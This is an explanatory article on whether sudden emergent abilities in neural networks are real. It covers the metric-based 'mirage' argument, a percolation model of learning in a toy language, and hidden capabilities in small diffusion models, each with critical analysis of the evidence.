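# Are emergent abilities real? The percolation and hidden-capability models and the "mirage" argument

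## Why might a sudden jump in ability be a mirage?

An emergent ability is a skill that large language models have and that smaller models of the same kind seem to lack. A language model is a neural network, a program with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. As developers built larger models in the early 2020s, most skills improved gradually, but a few did not. Accuracy at adding three-digit numbers, for example, stayed close to zero through several model sizes and then rose sharply in the largest ones. Since 2023 researchers have disagreed about whether such a jump reflects a real change in what the model has learned or comes from the way people score the answers.

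### Tokens, loss and scaling laws

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and training adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The loss measures how poorly the model predicts the text. For a single token, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, so a probability of 0.5 means a loss of 0.69, a probability of 0.9 means 0.11, and certainty means zero. Even a very small improvement lowers the loss. If training raises the probability of the correct token from 1% to 2%, the model will still almost never write it, but its loss on that token drops from 4.6 to 3.9.

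The average loss over a large body of text falls in a regular way as models grow. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss follows a power law. It is proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power −0.076, so each doubling of the model takes about 5% off the loss. They found similar curves for the amount of training data and the amount of computation. Researchers call these formulas scaling laws, although nobody has derived them from first principles. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats them as local empirical models and adds a floor that the loss approaches but does not cross.

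A model's performance on a single task can change abruptly while its overall loss falls smoothly, because one task is a tiny part of everything the model can write. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, compares this to the weather, where seasonal averages are much easier to predict than any one day. One of its examples is GPT-3, which OpenAI released in several sizes in 2020. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit sums right less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion version got 8% right, and the 175-billion version 80%.

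### The abilities that Wei and colleagues called emergent

Wei, Tay and colleagues named this pattern in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and concluded that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a graph of performance against model size, the line stays at the level of random guessing until some critical size, then rises well above it.

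The dozens of reported cases include arithmetic and Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing on Word in Context, and its developers suspected that the network's design or training objective was to blame. But Google's PaLM, which had none of the changes they had proposed, scored above chance once it reached 540 billion parameters, so the suspected flaw did not make the task impossible.

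Episodes like this one worry people who work on AI safety. Developers learn what a large model might do partly by testing smaller ones, and if a skill can appear between one size and the next, they get no warning from those tests. Ganguli and colleagues pointed out that their examples were harmless but that harmful abilities might appear in the same way. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that sudden jumps make planning difficult because it is hard to anticipate when a system will gain a strategically important ability. They add that researchers disagree on how unpredictable the jumps are.

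### How a smooth improvement can look like a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jump comes from the metric, the rule that turns a model's outputs into a score. On their account, the models improve smoothly, but a harsh metric makes the improvement look sudden.

The argument starts with a family of models whose loss per token falls smoothly with size. The probability of getting a token right, *p*, equals *e* raised to the power of minus the loss, so *p* rises smoothly as well. Now suppose that a correct answer is *L* tokens long and that the metric is exact match, which gives credit only if every token is correct. If the model's success on each token is independent of its success on the others, the chance of a fully correct answer is *p* multiplied by itself *L* times:

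exact match ≈ *p*^*L*

For an answer of five tokens, the numbers work out like this:

| Probability of each token being right (*p*) | Loss per token | Exact-match score | Expected wrong tokens out of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.61 | 0.0003 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.25 |

Raising per-token accuracy *p* from 0.2 to 0.5 adds 3 percentage points to the exact-match score, while an equal gain from 0.5 to 0.8 adds 30. Someone who saw only the exact-match column would think the models learned nothing for a long time and then suddenly improved. Longer answers make the bend sharper. At ten tokens, a model with *p* of 0.8 gets only 11% of answers fully right.

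Running the calculation backwards on GPT-3's three-digit sums gives a feel for how much this could explain. If each answer consisted of three independent digits, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% would correspond to per-digit accuracies of about 0.22, 0.43 and 0.93. That is still a large improvement, but much of it happens before the exact-match score looks impressive. (GPT-3 does not divide numbers neatly into single digits, so the figures are only a rough guide.)

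A metric that gives partial credit does not bend the curve this way. Schaeffer and colleagues used token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the correct one. Its expected value is roughly *L* × (1 − *p*), shown in the last column of the table, so it falls in proportion to each gain in *p*.

Exact match cannot explain every jump, because many of the published jumps occurred on multiple-choice tests, where the model has no long answer to get wrong. Wei and colleagues had warned that exact match might disguise gradual progress, and on six tasks they found that the loss improved at model sizes where the usual scores stayed near chance. But they judged the metric to be an incomplete explanation at best, partly because of the multiple-choice cases. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the usual multiple-choice grade also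 has a threshold. It is 1 if the model puts more probability on the correct option than on any other, and 0 otherwise. If a question has two options and the probability on the correct one rises from 0.45 to 0.55, the grade changes from 0 to 1. If this happens on many questions at about the same model size, the average rises sharply. The Brier score, an older measure from weather forecasting, has no such threshold. For a question with two outcomes, it is the squared gap between 1 and the probability on the correct outcome, so the same change takes it from 0.30 to 0.20, where lower is better.

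This explanation depends on the loss falling smoothly on the task in question, which a scaling law for average text does not guarantee. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) reports direct evidence for arithmetic, where the loss on the correct answer fell smoothly as models grew.

### Too few questions and too few models

Small test sets make the illusion worse. A test with 100 questions cannot yield a score between 0 and 1%, a limit that Schaeffer and colleagues call the resolution of the test. The model in the top row of the table would get about one answer in 3,000 fully right. On 100 questions it would score zero about 97 times out of 100, and a reader would conclude that it could not do the task at all. On 10,000 questions it would probably get about three right, which is a poor score but above zero.

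Gaps between model sizes can also make smooth improvement look like a sudden jump. When Schaeffer and colleagues ran their experiments, OpenAI offered the public four models of the GPT-3 family, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The largest was about 26 times the size of the next, and nobody could see what happened in between. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) finds the same problem in the original studies of emergence, where a steep but smooth S-shaped curve can look like a break because about five models are spread over many orders of magnitude. That study combined results from many more models and recovered smooth curves for tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent. Results from models that were barely better than chance were often enough to forecast where the curve would steepen.

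### Three tests of the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues derived predictions from their explanation and tested them, because it is easy to devise an explanation that fits cases already known. They first had GPT-3 and InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions, multiply two two-digit numbers and add two four-digit numbers. Each prompt contained two worked examples. Under exact match, the jump appeared when the answer was four or five digits long. When they rescored the same outputs with token edit distance, performance improved steadily with model size.

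Next they kept exact match but generated more test questions, and every model in the family, including the smallest, scored above chance. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula *p*^*L* predicts, while edit distance grew roughly in proportion to length. This is the strongest of the tests because the outputs stayed fixed when the metric changed, and the results could have contradicted the formula's prediction about length. It covers only two arithmetic tasks and one family of models.

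To test a wider range of tasks, Schaeffer and colleagues used BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. *Beyond the Imitation Game* (Srivastava et al., 2022), which introduced BIG-Bench, had already reported that tasks with sudden breakthroughs often involve several steps or brittle metrics. Schaeffer and colleagues reasoned that jumps caused by the models themselves should appear under any reasonable metric. They measured jumps with an existing emergence score, which divides the overall change in performance by the typical change between neighbouring model sizes. The score is high when one change is much larger than the rest. Of the 39 preferred metrics in BIG-Bench, at most 5 showed any sign of emergence. In a separate list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had labelled by hand, more than 92% appeared under one of two metrics, exact match or multiple-choice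 grade.

Counts like these may partly reflect which metrics BIG-Bench applies most often. Schaeffer and colleagues found stronger evidence when they took tasks on which LaMDA, a Google model family, had shown a jump under the multiple-choice grade and rescored them with the Brier score. The jumps disappeared. The researchers also suggested that some published jumps might be flukes, because more than 200 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families give more than 80,000 combinations in which a jump could appear by chance.

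In their last test, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately tried to create emergent abilities in image-processing networks, where, as far as they knew, nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when they counted only the images whose error fell below a fixed cutoff, the networks suddenly appeared to gain the ability to reconstruct images, at least for some cutoffs. They got the same effect with networks that classify handwritten characters by giving credit only when a whole set of characters was right. These experiments show that a thresholded metric is enough to produce a jump, but not whether it produced any particular jump in a language model.

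Forecasters have applied this lesson by using continuous metrics. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes DataDecide, a large experiment in which such metrics made results on several standard benchmarks more than 80% predictable from runs that used 0.01% of the target computation.

### What the argument does and does not claim

The paper won an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. It is easy to remember as claiming more than it does, partly because some of the early wording was stronger. In the preprint, Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that the choice of metric was "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities, and Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that the mirage existed only because of that choice. The published version says "possibly responsible for some claimed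 emergent abilities", and states explicitly that it does not claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

The mathematics is an illustration. It assumes that errors in different tokens are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is not true, since an error in one digit of a sum often goes with an error in the next. They defend the assumption because the resulting curves resemble the published ones. The argument also requires only that the loss fall smoothly, not that it follow an exact power law. Several models with reported jumps, including PaLM, Gopher and Chinchilla, were private at the time, so nobody outside the companies could rescore their answers.

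The mirage argument concerns the fixed outputs of finished models of different sizes. A single network can also improve suddenly during training. Schaeffer and colleagues treat one well-known case, called grokking, as a separate phenomenon. In grokking, a network does well on its training examples long before it does well on new ones. Ekdeep Singh Lubana, Hidenori Tanaka and colleagues came to dispute the mirage argument by following single networks through training.

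## How does the percolation model explain a sudden jump?

When a language model suddenly improves, researchers usually cannot tell what it has just learned, because ordinary text contains more patterns than anyone could list. In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network from scratch on a small language they had invented, so they knew all its rules and could check at any point in training which ones the network followed. They also proposed a mathematical model for one of the changes they saw, based on percolation, a process studied in physics in which scattered links in a random network join into one large cluster.

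### A narrower definition of emergence

Lubana and colleagues argue that machine learning never properly defined emergence, so people have used the word for several mechanisms. They set three conditions for calling an ability emergent. First, performance on a task that needs the ability must improve discontinuously as the model, the data or the computation grows. Second, several tasks must improve this way together. Third, the jump must coincide with the network learning a general pattern in the process that generates the data, such as a grammar, that makes many tasks easier. If several tasks improve together, they probably depend on something in common, and the third condition requires researchers to find out what it is.

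The wording of the first condition changed between versions. In the preprint, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) required a "nonlinear" improvement, which is weaker than requiring a discontinuous one.

The definition follows the way physicists describe a phase transition. As water cools, its properties change gradually, then abruptly at the freezing point. Physicists track such a change with an order parameter, a quantity that shows whether a structure has formed. For a crystal, it can be how regularly the bonds between neighbouring particles line up, and for a gas condensing into a liquid, it is the density. Lubana and colleagues want similar measurements for neural networks. For example, a direct test of whether a network has learned the grammar should indicate when the tasks that depend on grammar will improve.

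The comparison has limits. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) relays a warning that deep learning operates far from thermal equilibrium, so "phase transition" is a metaphor for a qualitative change in training. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the term as meaningful only if the order parameter tracks an internal mechanism, not just final accuracy. Lubana and colleagues calculate their order parameter mostly from the sentences the network writes, so it only partly meets that standard.

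### An artificial language with two kinds of rules

The first kind of rule is a grammar. Every sentence consists of a subject phrase and a verb phrase. The verb phrase has a 40% chance of describing the subject, as in "the fire was large", and a 40% chance of relating the subject to an object, as in "the man walked to the building". It has a 20% chance of joining two further verb phrases with a conjunction, so some sentences become very long.

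The second kind, which Lubana and colleagues call type constraints, restricts which words may appear together. In English, for example, a man can walk but a telephone cannot. In the artificial language, every noun, or entity, belongs to one of ten classes, each with its own properties. Descriptive constraints determine which descriptors, such as "tall", can apply to an entity, and relative constraints determine which subjects and objects a verb can take. The English words here are illustrations, and the network reads labels such as "subj5" and "descriptor1496" instead.

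The main experiment used 900 entities and 18,000 properties, split evenly into ten classes. Each class had 90 entities and 1,800 properties, which made 1.62 million valid pairs in total. The training sentences paired each entity with only a random 15% of the properties in its class, or about 270. Two entities from the same class shared about 40 of these properties on average, and this overlap was a clue that they belonged together.

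The network was a two-layer GPT, a very small version of the type of model behind ChatGPT. It trained on 128 newly generated sentences at each step, for up to 100,000 steps. Unlike in grokking experiments, the network almost never saw the same training example twice, so the number of steps also measures the amount of data, and the network could not succeed by memorising whole sentences.

In 80% of the training examples, the network wrote a valid sentence from nothing (free generation). In 10%, it put the words of a shuffled sentence back in order (unscrambling). In the last 10%, it wrote a sentence containing a few given words (conditional generation). Unscrambling is one of the tasks on which Wei and colleagues had reported a jump.

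### Three phases of learning

The network learned the grammar first. After about 100 steps, it began to write grammatical sentences and, at the same time, to put more words in the right place when unscrambling. It was still poor at both narrower tasks.

At around 1,000 steps, just as grammaticality reached its maximum, the network's success on relative constraints rose from almost zero to almost perfect. The loss on all three tasks fell at the same point, most visibly for free generation. Lubana and colleagues cite this drop against the mirage argument because loss is a continuous metric. Shortly afterwards, unscrambling and conditional generation also improved suddenly. In unscrambling, the gain came from sentences that require only grammar and the right verbs, while sentences with descriptors hardly improved.

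Success on descriptive constraints stayed slightly above 10% during this second phase. A network that chose descriptors at random would do about as well, since one property in ten belongs to the right class. After about 10,000 steps, the score began to climb in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, so each doubling of the steps added about the same amount, and it eventually reached 30–35%. Unscrambling and conditional generation began a similar climb after a short delay.

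Lubana and colleagues conclude that the network had started to infer pairs it had never seen. They estimate that a network that only memorised pairs would score about 15%, and at most 20%, at the start of this climb. Their estimate adds the 10% from guessing to the share of valid pairs the network could have memorised by then. That share grows with training but cannot exceed the 15% of pairs that ever appear, so by the same reasoning memorisation would level off at 25%.

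This argument is weaker than it looks because the pairs were not chosen at random. In free generation the network chooses them itself, so it could pass the check by repeating pairs it had already seen. A comparison in the appendix gives better evidence against pure memorisation. The network assigned almost the same probability to sentences with any valid pairs, most of which it had never seen, as to sentences with pairs from its training data, and much lower probabilities to sentences that broke the constraints. Pure memorisation would have produced a clear gap between the seen and unseen pairs.

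### How a network could infer a pair it has never seen

Suppose the training data mention a man walking, a stoic man, a lawyer walking and a telephone ringing. Lubana and colleagues record such data in a matrix, *D*, with one row for each entity, one column for each property, and a 1 wherever the data contain the pair. Multiplying *D* by its transpose (*D* with its rows and columns swapped) gives the number of properties that any two entities share. Man and Lawyer share one, walking, and Lawyer and Telephone share none. Multiplying the result by *D* passes each entity's properties on to the entities that share something with it. The table shows each entry before and after this calculation.

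| | Walk | Stoic | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 1 → 3 | 1 → 2 | 0 → 0 |
| Lawyer | 1 → 2 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 0 |
| Telephone | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 1 → 1 |

The entry for Lawyer and Stoic is now 1, although the data contain no stoic lawyer. A chain of three links joins them: lawyers walk, men also walk, and men can be stoic. The entry for Lawyer and Ring is still 0, and repeating the calculation would never change it, because no chain connects the two. In general, *n* rounds give the matrix (*DD*ᵀ)ⁿ*D*, whose non-zero entries are the pairs joined by a chain of at most 2*n* + 1 links.

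In this model, a chain of seen pairs must connect an entity to a property before the network can learn that their unseen pairing is valid. Training starts with no links, and each descriptive sentence adds one. As links accumulate, small clusters form and merge. Percolation theory describes how the largest cluster grows during this process.

### Where the threshold comes from

Let |E| be the number of entities, |K| the number of properties, and *p* the probability that the data have linked any given entity to any given property. Each entity is then linked to about *p*|K| properties, and each of those properties is linked to about *p*|E| other entities. Going from an entity to its properties and back therefore reaches about *p*²|E||K| new entities.

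If this number is below one, most chains soon die out and the clusters stay small. If it is above one, each round tends to reach more entities than the last, and a single cluster spreads through a sizeable part of the network. The change happens when *p*²|E||K| equals one, which gives

*p* ≈ 1/√(|E||K|)

*Random Oxford Graphs* gives the same condition for two-sided random networks. A giant cluster appears when the average number of links per node on one side, multiplied by the average on the other, exceeds one. For their formal derivation, Lubana and colleagues use a method from *Random graphs with arbitrary degree distributions and their applications* (Newman, Strogatz and Watts, 2001), which also works when some nodes have many more links than others.

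There are |E||K| possible pairs, so the threshold corresponds to √(|E||K|) links. For 900 entities and 18,000 properties, that is about 4,025 links, or one in every 4,025 possible pairs. An average entity then has about 4.5 links and an average property about 0.22, and the two numbers multiply to one. Dividing the entities and properties into ten classes does not affect the total, because each class of 90 entities and 1,800 properties needs about 402 links.

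The largest cluster's share of the network starts from zero at the threshold and at first grows in proportion to the number of links added beyond it. Physicists call this a second-order, or continuous, transition. According to the standard equations for a network of these proportions, the largest cluster contains about 28% of the entities and 7% of the properties when there are 10% more links than the threshold. With twice the threshold number, it contains more than 95% of the entities but only about 35% of the properties, because most properties have no link yet. The curve's slope changes abruptly at the threshold, but the cluster's share does not jump. This fits the "nonlinear" improvement in the preprint's definition better than the "discontinuous" one in the published version.

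### Does the transition move as the model predicts?

Early in training, each step adds roughly the same number of new pairs. If the threshold number of links grows with the square root of the number of properties, the number of steps needed to reach it should too, so a language with four times as many properties should take twice as long to reach the transition. To test this, Lubana and colleagues trained networks on languages with between 14,800 and 38,800 properties. They divided the number of steps by the square root of the number of properties and checked whether the bends in the learning curves lined up.

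They did line up for descriptive constraints in free generation and for the probability the network gave to a valid descriptor. The number of descriptive properties had no visible effect on when the network learned the grammar or the relative constraints. This is encouraging, because the model gives a reason for the descriptive transition to move but not for the other two.

The test is fairly weak, however. The largest language had only 2.6 times as many properties as the smallest, so its jump was predicted to come only 1.6 times as late. Each comparison also held the number of entities fixed, so the formula's dependence on that number was not directly tested. Nobody has an efficient way to measure the largest cluster inside a network, so the researchers used substitutes such as accuracy and probability. For the probability measure, any exponent between 0.5 and 1 aligned the curves reasonably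 well, though the researchers judged from a second version of the plot that 0.5 was closer.

In unscrambling, the point where accuracy starts to rise for sentences with descriptors scales with |K| to the power of 1.5, rather than following the square-root rule, so four times as many properties would mean eight times as many steps. A second method, which fits two straight lines to each curve and takes the point where they meet, gives an exponent of 1.4. Lubana and colleagues reported in the preprint that the exponent rose from 1.5 to nearly 2 when they doubled the number of entities to 1,800, while the exponent for descriptive constraints in free generation stayed at 0.5. They have no explanation for this, but suspect that the network must also learn a separate procedure for reordering words.

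The exponent for unscrambling even depends on the metric. It is 0.5 for how highly the network ranks the correct descriptor, 1.5 for accuracy, and 2 for the log-probability of the whole sentence. This dependence is a problem because the debate is about whether metrics create the effects that people see.

### The predicted threshold comes too early

The model predicts the number of links at which the jump should occur, as well as a rate of change, and that number can be checked against the training details in the appendix. Each step uses 128 sentences, of which about a quarter are descriptive, so the network sees around 32 entity–property pairs per step. At that rate it would reach the predicted threshold of 4,025 pairs after about 126 steps. The third phase begins at around 10,000 steps, roughly 80 times the predicted number. According to the appendix, the corresponding bend in the loss curves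 comes earlier, between 1,000 and 7,000 steps, but even 1,000 steps is about eight times the prediction. By step 10,000 the network has seen about 180,000 different pairs, more than 40 times the threshold.

The gap may arise partly because the percolation model allows chains of any length. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that the match with percolation is exact only in that case, and a two-layer network may not be able to follow long chains. If the network could use only chains of three links, like the one from Lawyer to Stoic, it would need about 30,000 linked pairs before an entity could reach most of the properties in its class. That would take about 930 steps, which is still early.

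A more promising repair is to count a pair as a link only after it has appeared several times. Lubana and colleagues assume four appearances in their estimate of memorisation. After about 7,300 steps, each of the 243,000 pairs in the training data has appeared about once on average, but by chance 1.7% of them, or about 4,025 pairs, have appeared at least four times. This roughly corrects the simple model's timing, but it makes the scaling wrong, which the simple model had right. The number of steps would now grow with |K| to the power of about 0.85, instead of the 0.5 that Lubana and colleagues report.

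*The Concept Percolation Hypothesis*, an earlier workshop paper by Lubana et al. (2024), described percolation as "a qualitative theory", which is still fair. *From Approximation to Emergence* makes the stronger claim that a capability appears if and only if the graph of learned regularities percolates. The experiments show that one transition moves at about the predicted rate when the number of properties changes, which is not enough to establish that rule.

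### The steepest jump lies outside the model

The percolation model applies only to the third phase, where the curve bends and then climbs slowly. The most dramatic change in the experiment occurs at around 1,000 steps, when performance on relative constraints rises from almost zero to almost perfect. Lubana and colleagues observe that this happens as soon as the network has mastered the grammar, but their equations do not describe the rise.

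The jump may involve attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next prediction. *The emergence of sparse attention* uses a theoretical model and experiments on small networks to study how attention comes to concentrate on a few relevant tokens, and finds that the timing of this change follows power laws. In the preprint, Lubana and colleagues examined their network's attention every 1,000 steps and first saw a concentrated pattern at around step 1,000. This is consistent with attention playing a role, but observations 1,000 steps apart cannot show whether the pattern formed before, during or after the jump.

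## Can a model have an ability that its answers do not show?

A model can fail a test because it lacks an ability or because the test did not bring the ability out. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence (having an ability) from performance (using it in a particular situation). A bilingual person who always answers in English still knows the other language. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, apply this distinction to networks in training. They argue that a small image generator suddenly learned to combine two concepts about 2,000 training steps before it did so in response to ordinary prompts. If they are right, a test score can stay flat long after the network has learned an ability, and may never jump.

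### An earlier experiment with coloured shapes

The work builds on an experiment by Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*. They trained diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and gradually removing it. Each prompt was three digits, which stood for a shape (circle or triangle), a colour (red or blue) and a size (large or small). The training data covered four of the eight combinations: large red circles, and the three kinds of object that differ from them in one respect. The researchers then asked the models to generate the other four.

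The model learned the new combinations in order of how many concepts differed from the closest training example. Blue objects that differed in one concept appeared after about 20 passes through the data. Small blue triangles, which differed in two, appeared suddenly after about 40 passes.

Okawa and colleagues attribute the jump to multiplication. An image of a small blue triangle must have the right shape, colour and size, so they used classifiers (networks trained to recognise each property) and multiplied the three resulting probabilities. When they used an additive score instead, the same progress looked smooth. The multiplication is almost the same as in the mirage argument's exact-match formula, *p*^*L*, but Okawa and colleagues consider the smooth curve misleading, rather than the jump, because a model that gets the shape and size right but not the colour still cannot draw a small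 blue triangle.

They illustrate the idea with a simple formula. If a network has a chance *q* of learning each of *n* basic abilities at every step, the probability that it has learned all of them after *t* steps is (1 − (1 − *q*)^*t*)^*n*. With *q* at 5%, the probability after 20 steps is 64% for one ability but 26% for three. In the experiment, multiplication was only part of the explanation, because the colour score stayed low until late in training, and this alone would have kept the product low.

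### Concept space, concept signal and capability

Park and colleagues wanted to see which concepts a network had learned at each point in training. They assume that a process *G* turns a list of independent numbers *z*, such as an object's colour and size, into an image. The concept space is the set of all such lists, with one axis per concept. To place a network in this space, the researchers have it generate images from a fixed prompt and use classifiers to estimate the colour and size. The average estimates give a point, which traces a path as training continues.

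The concept signal measures how much the image changes when one concept changes:

σᵢ = |∂*G*(*z*)/∂*z*ᵢ|

If the reds and blues in the training data are both close to purple, for example, the colour signal is weak. Diffusion models learn by reducing a squared error, and getting a concept wrong adds more to that error when the concept's signal is strong.

Park and colleagues define a capability as being able to alter a concept. A network has this capability if, for any kind of object in its training data, it can also produce the kind that differs only in that concept. The definition doesn't restrict how people prompt the network, so a success that requires intervening on its internal representations still counts.

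### A detour on the way to small blue circles

In the main experiment, the training data contained large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, with 2,048 images of each. The network then had to draw small blue circles, which it had never seen. The researchers varied the contrast between red and blue and the difference between large and small, and counted the training steps the network needed to reach 80% accuracy on small blue circles. The network learned a concept, color or size, faster when the difference in that concept was larger.

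The signals also determined which mistakes the network made first. When size had the stronger signal, a request for a small blue circle at first produced small red circles, and when colour had the stronger signal, it produced large blue ones. Park and colleagues call this concept memorisation, meaning that the network responds to an unfamiliar prompt as if it were a familiar one. In concept space, the path heads towards one of the training examples, then turns sharply towards the correct corner. The more unequal the signals, the longer the network takes to stop producing the wrong image.

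The loss curve does not show when this turn happens, because the loss is measured only on the three kinds of circle in the training data, and the network can draw those well without being able to combine small with blue. In the percolation experiment, by contrast, the loss dropped along with the change in ability.

Park and colleagues also wrote equations that reproduce the paths. The researchers choose when the target in these equations moves from the wrong corner to the right one, so the equations describe the turn without explaining it.

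### Abilities that ordinary prompts do not bring out

Park and colleagues suspected that the network could already combine size and colour at the turn, although its images were still wrong. To test this, they saved checkpoints from five runs with a weak colour signal and asked each checkpoint for small blue circles in three ways. The prompts specified colours as amounts of red, green and blue, each between 0 and 1.

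| Method | What the researchers changed | When small blue circles appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | Nothing: blue was (0.4, 0.4, 0.6), as in training | After about 8,000 steps in some runs, never in others |
| Exaggerated prompt | Made the blue stronger, up to (0.05, 0.05, 0.95) | After about 6,000 steps in every run |
| Latent intervention | Added "blue" to the network's internal representation of the prompt and subtracted "large" | After about 6,000 steps in every run |

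For the latent intervention, they replaced the internal representation *h* with *h* + α*h*(blue) − β*h*(large) and tried four values each of α and β. For the exaggerated prompts, they tried five strengths and reported the best result.

None of the methods worked before the turn. This serves as a control, because methods that could create small blue circles in any network should also have worked earlier in training. Classifier-free guidance, a standard technique for making images follow their prompts more closely, also helped only after the turn. Park and colleagues conclude that the network learned in two phases. It first became able to combine the concepts, at about the same time in every run, and later, if at all, learned to do so in response to ordinary prompts.

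They found a similar gap when the training prompts were incomplete. The network learned from red circles, blue circles and red triangles, but half of the prompts for red triangles did not mention the colour. It had to draw blue triangles. Exaggerated prompts reached 100% accuracy after about 1,000 steps, while ordinary prompts still failed in three of five runs after 2,000 steps.

The researchers also used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and left women wearing hats out of the training data. When they asked for a woman with a hat, the network still produced women without hats through 2 million steps of training. With latent interventions, it began to produce women with hats after about 500,000 steps.

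### How much depends on the scoring

The mirage argument is a reason to check whether Park and colleagues scored these images with a cutoff. Their paths through concept space use the average of the classifiers' probabilities, which has no cutoff. When they compare prompting methods, they report "accuracy" without saying whether it has a cutoff. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (Farid, Sahay and colleagues, 2025) describes the group's method as having a cutoff, with an image counted as correct only if the classifiers rank the right value highest for every concept.

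Even the averaged probabilities could make a gradual change look abrupt. The classifiers were 100% accurate on test images, and such a classifier may switch from "red" to "blue" over a narrow range of purples. Plotting the actual colour of the circles would better show how sharp the turn is.

The researchers scored all the images in the same way, so scoring alone cannot explain why one method works and another fails on the same checkpoint. Scoring could still make the gap look larger than it is. For example, an ordinary prompt might produce a purple circle that narrowly counts as red, while a slightly bluer one from the other method would count as a complete success.

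### The mathematics of the detour

In *Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization*, Yang, Park and colleagues (2024) study why a network's output might move toward the wrong answer before turning toward the right one. They use a problem simple enough to solve, replacing images with points in space. Each training cluster lies along its own axis, at a distance μ from the origin that represents the strength of the concept signal. The network must learn to output the point it receives. Throughout training, the researchers track its output for a test point that combines all the concepts, much as a small blue circle combines small with blue.

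For a network with one layer that starts from very small weights, the share of concept *k* that it has learned by time *t* is approximately

1 − e^(−*a*ₖ*t*), where *a*ₖ = σₖ² + μₖ²/*s*

Here *s* is the number of concepts, and σₖ is the spread of the data along that axis (Park and colleagues use the same letter for the concept signal). If the spread is small, doubling the signal makes learning about four times as fast. This explains the order in which the network learns the concepts, but in this model each concept improves independently and the path has no detour.

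The detour appears when the network has two layers. Suppose there are two concepts and the first has the stronger signal, so *a*₁ is larger than *a*₂. The network's behaviour then depends on three numbers. Two of them, *w*₁₁ and *w*₂₂, set how strongly each concept affects its own output and should end at 1. The third, *w*₁₂, sets how strongly each concept affects the other's output and should end at 0.

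While all three are tiny, they grow exponentially, at rates of 2*a*₁ for *w*₁₁, *a*₁ + *a*₂ for the leak and 2*a*₂ for *w*₂₂. The leak therefore grows faster than the weaker concept's own connection. If the leak is positive, it pushes the weaker concept's output in the right direction on the test point, because the stronger concept is present there too, so the network seems to be learning the combination. Once *w*₁₁ gets close to 1, the leak's growth rate becomes (*a*₂ − *a*₁)/2, which is negative, so the leak shrinks and the output falls back towards the training example that has only the stronger concept. Eventually *w*₂₂ grows and the output turns towards the correct answer.

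The test error therefore falls, rises and falls again. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a diffusion model to draw small blue circles.

The equations also suggest why the final turn looks sudden. With the leak gone, *w*₂₂ follows an S-shaped curve. If it starts at 0.001, it takes slightly longer to reach 0.1 than to go from 0.1 to 0.9. The growth is continuous, but most of the visible change comes at the end.

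This theory does not explain hidden capabilities. Yang and colleagues did not try interventions, and their simplified network has no separate part that processes prompts. Because its output is proportional to its input, exaggerated prompts would work earlier in training than ordinary ones. When *w*₂₂ is a third of its final value, an input three times as strong produces the right answer. The strongest blue that Park and colleagues used was about three times as far from red as the ordinary blue. But in the theory *w*₂₂ normally keeps growing until ordinary inputs work too. If the leak is too large at the start, it suppresses *w*₂₂ to nearly zero, and then a threefold exaggeration would not help either. Neither case matches the runs in which exaggerated prompts worked and ordinary ones never did.

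### Tests in other and larger models

Aparicio Rodriguez, Miscouridou and Borovykh (2025), in *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models*, tested whether steering can make fully trained networks produce concepts that prompts fail to produce. Steering adds a fixed vector to the network's internal representations. They found the vector by keeping the network unchanged and adjusting the vector until it helped the network reconstruct example images of the target concept.

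Each image in the synthetic data showed one coloured shape partly covering another. A model trained without any images of a square in front could not produce a green square in front of a red triangle when prompted, but steering it worked more than half the time. Steering was much less useful when the captions never mentioned a concept. If the captions described fewer than two of the four properties in an image, average success fell below 30%.

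Steering had mixed results in Stable Diffusion v1.5, a widely used image generator. It improved drawings of beakers, but often failed to make people walk to the left and sometimes turned them to the right instead. Steering towards black-and-white rainbows improved some images, removed the rainbow from others and left others in colour. These tests used finished models, so they cannot show whether a hidden ability appeared suddenly during training.

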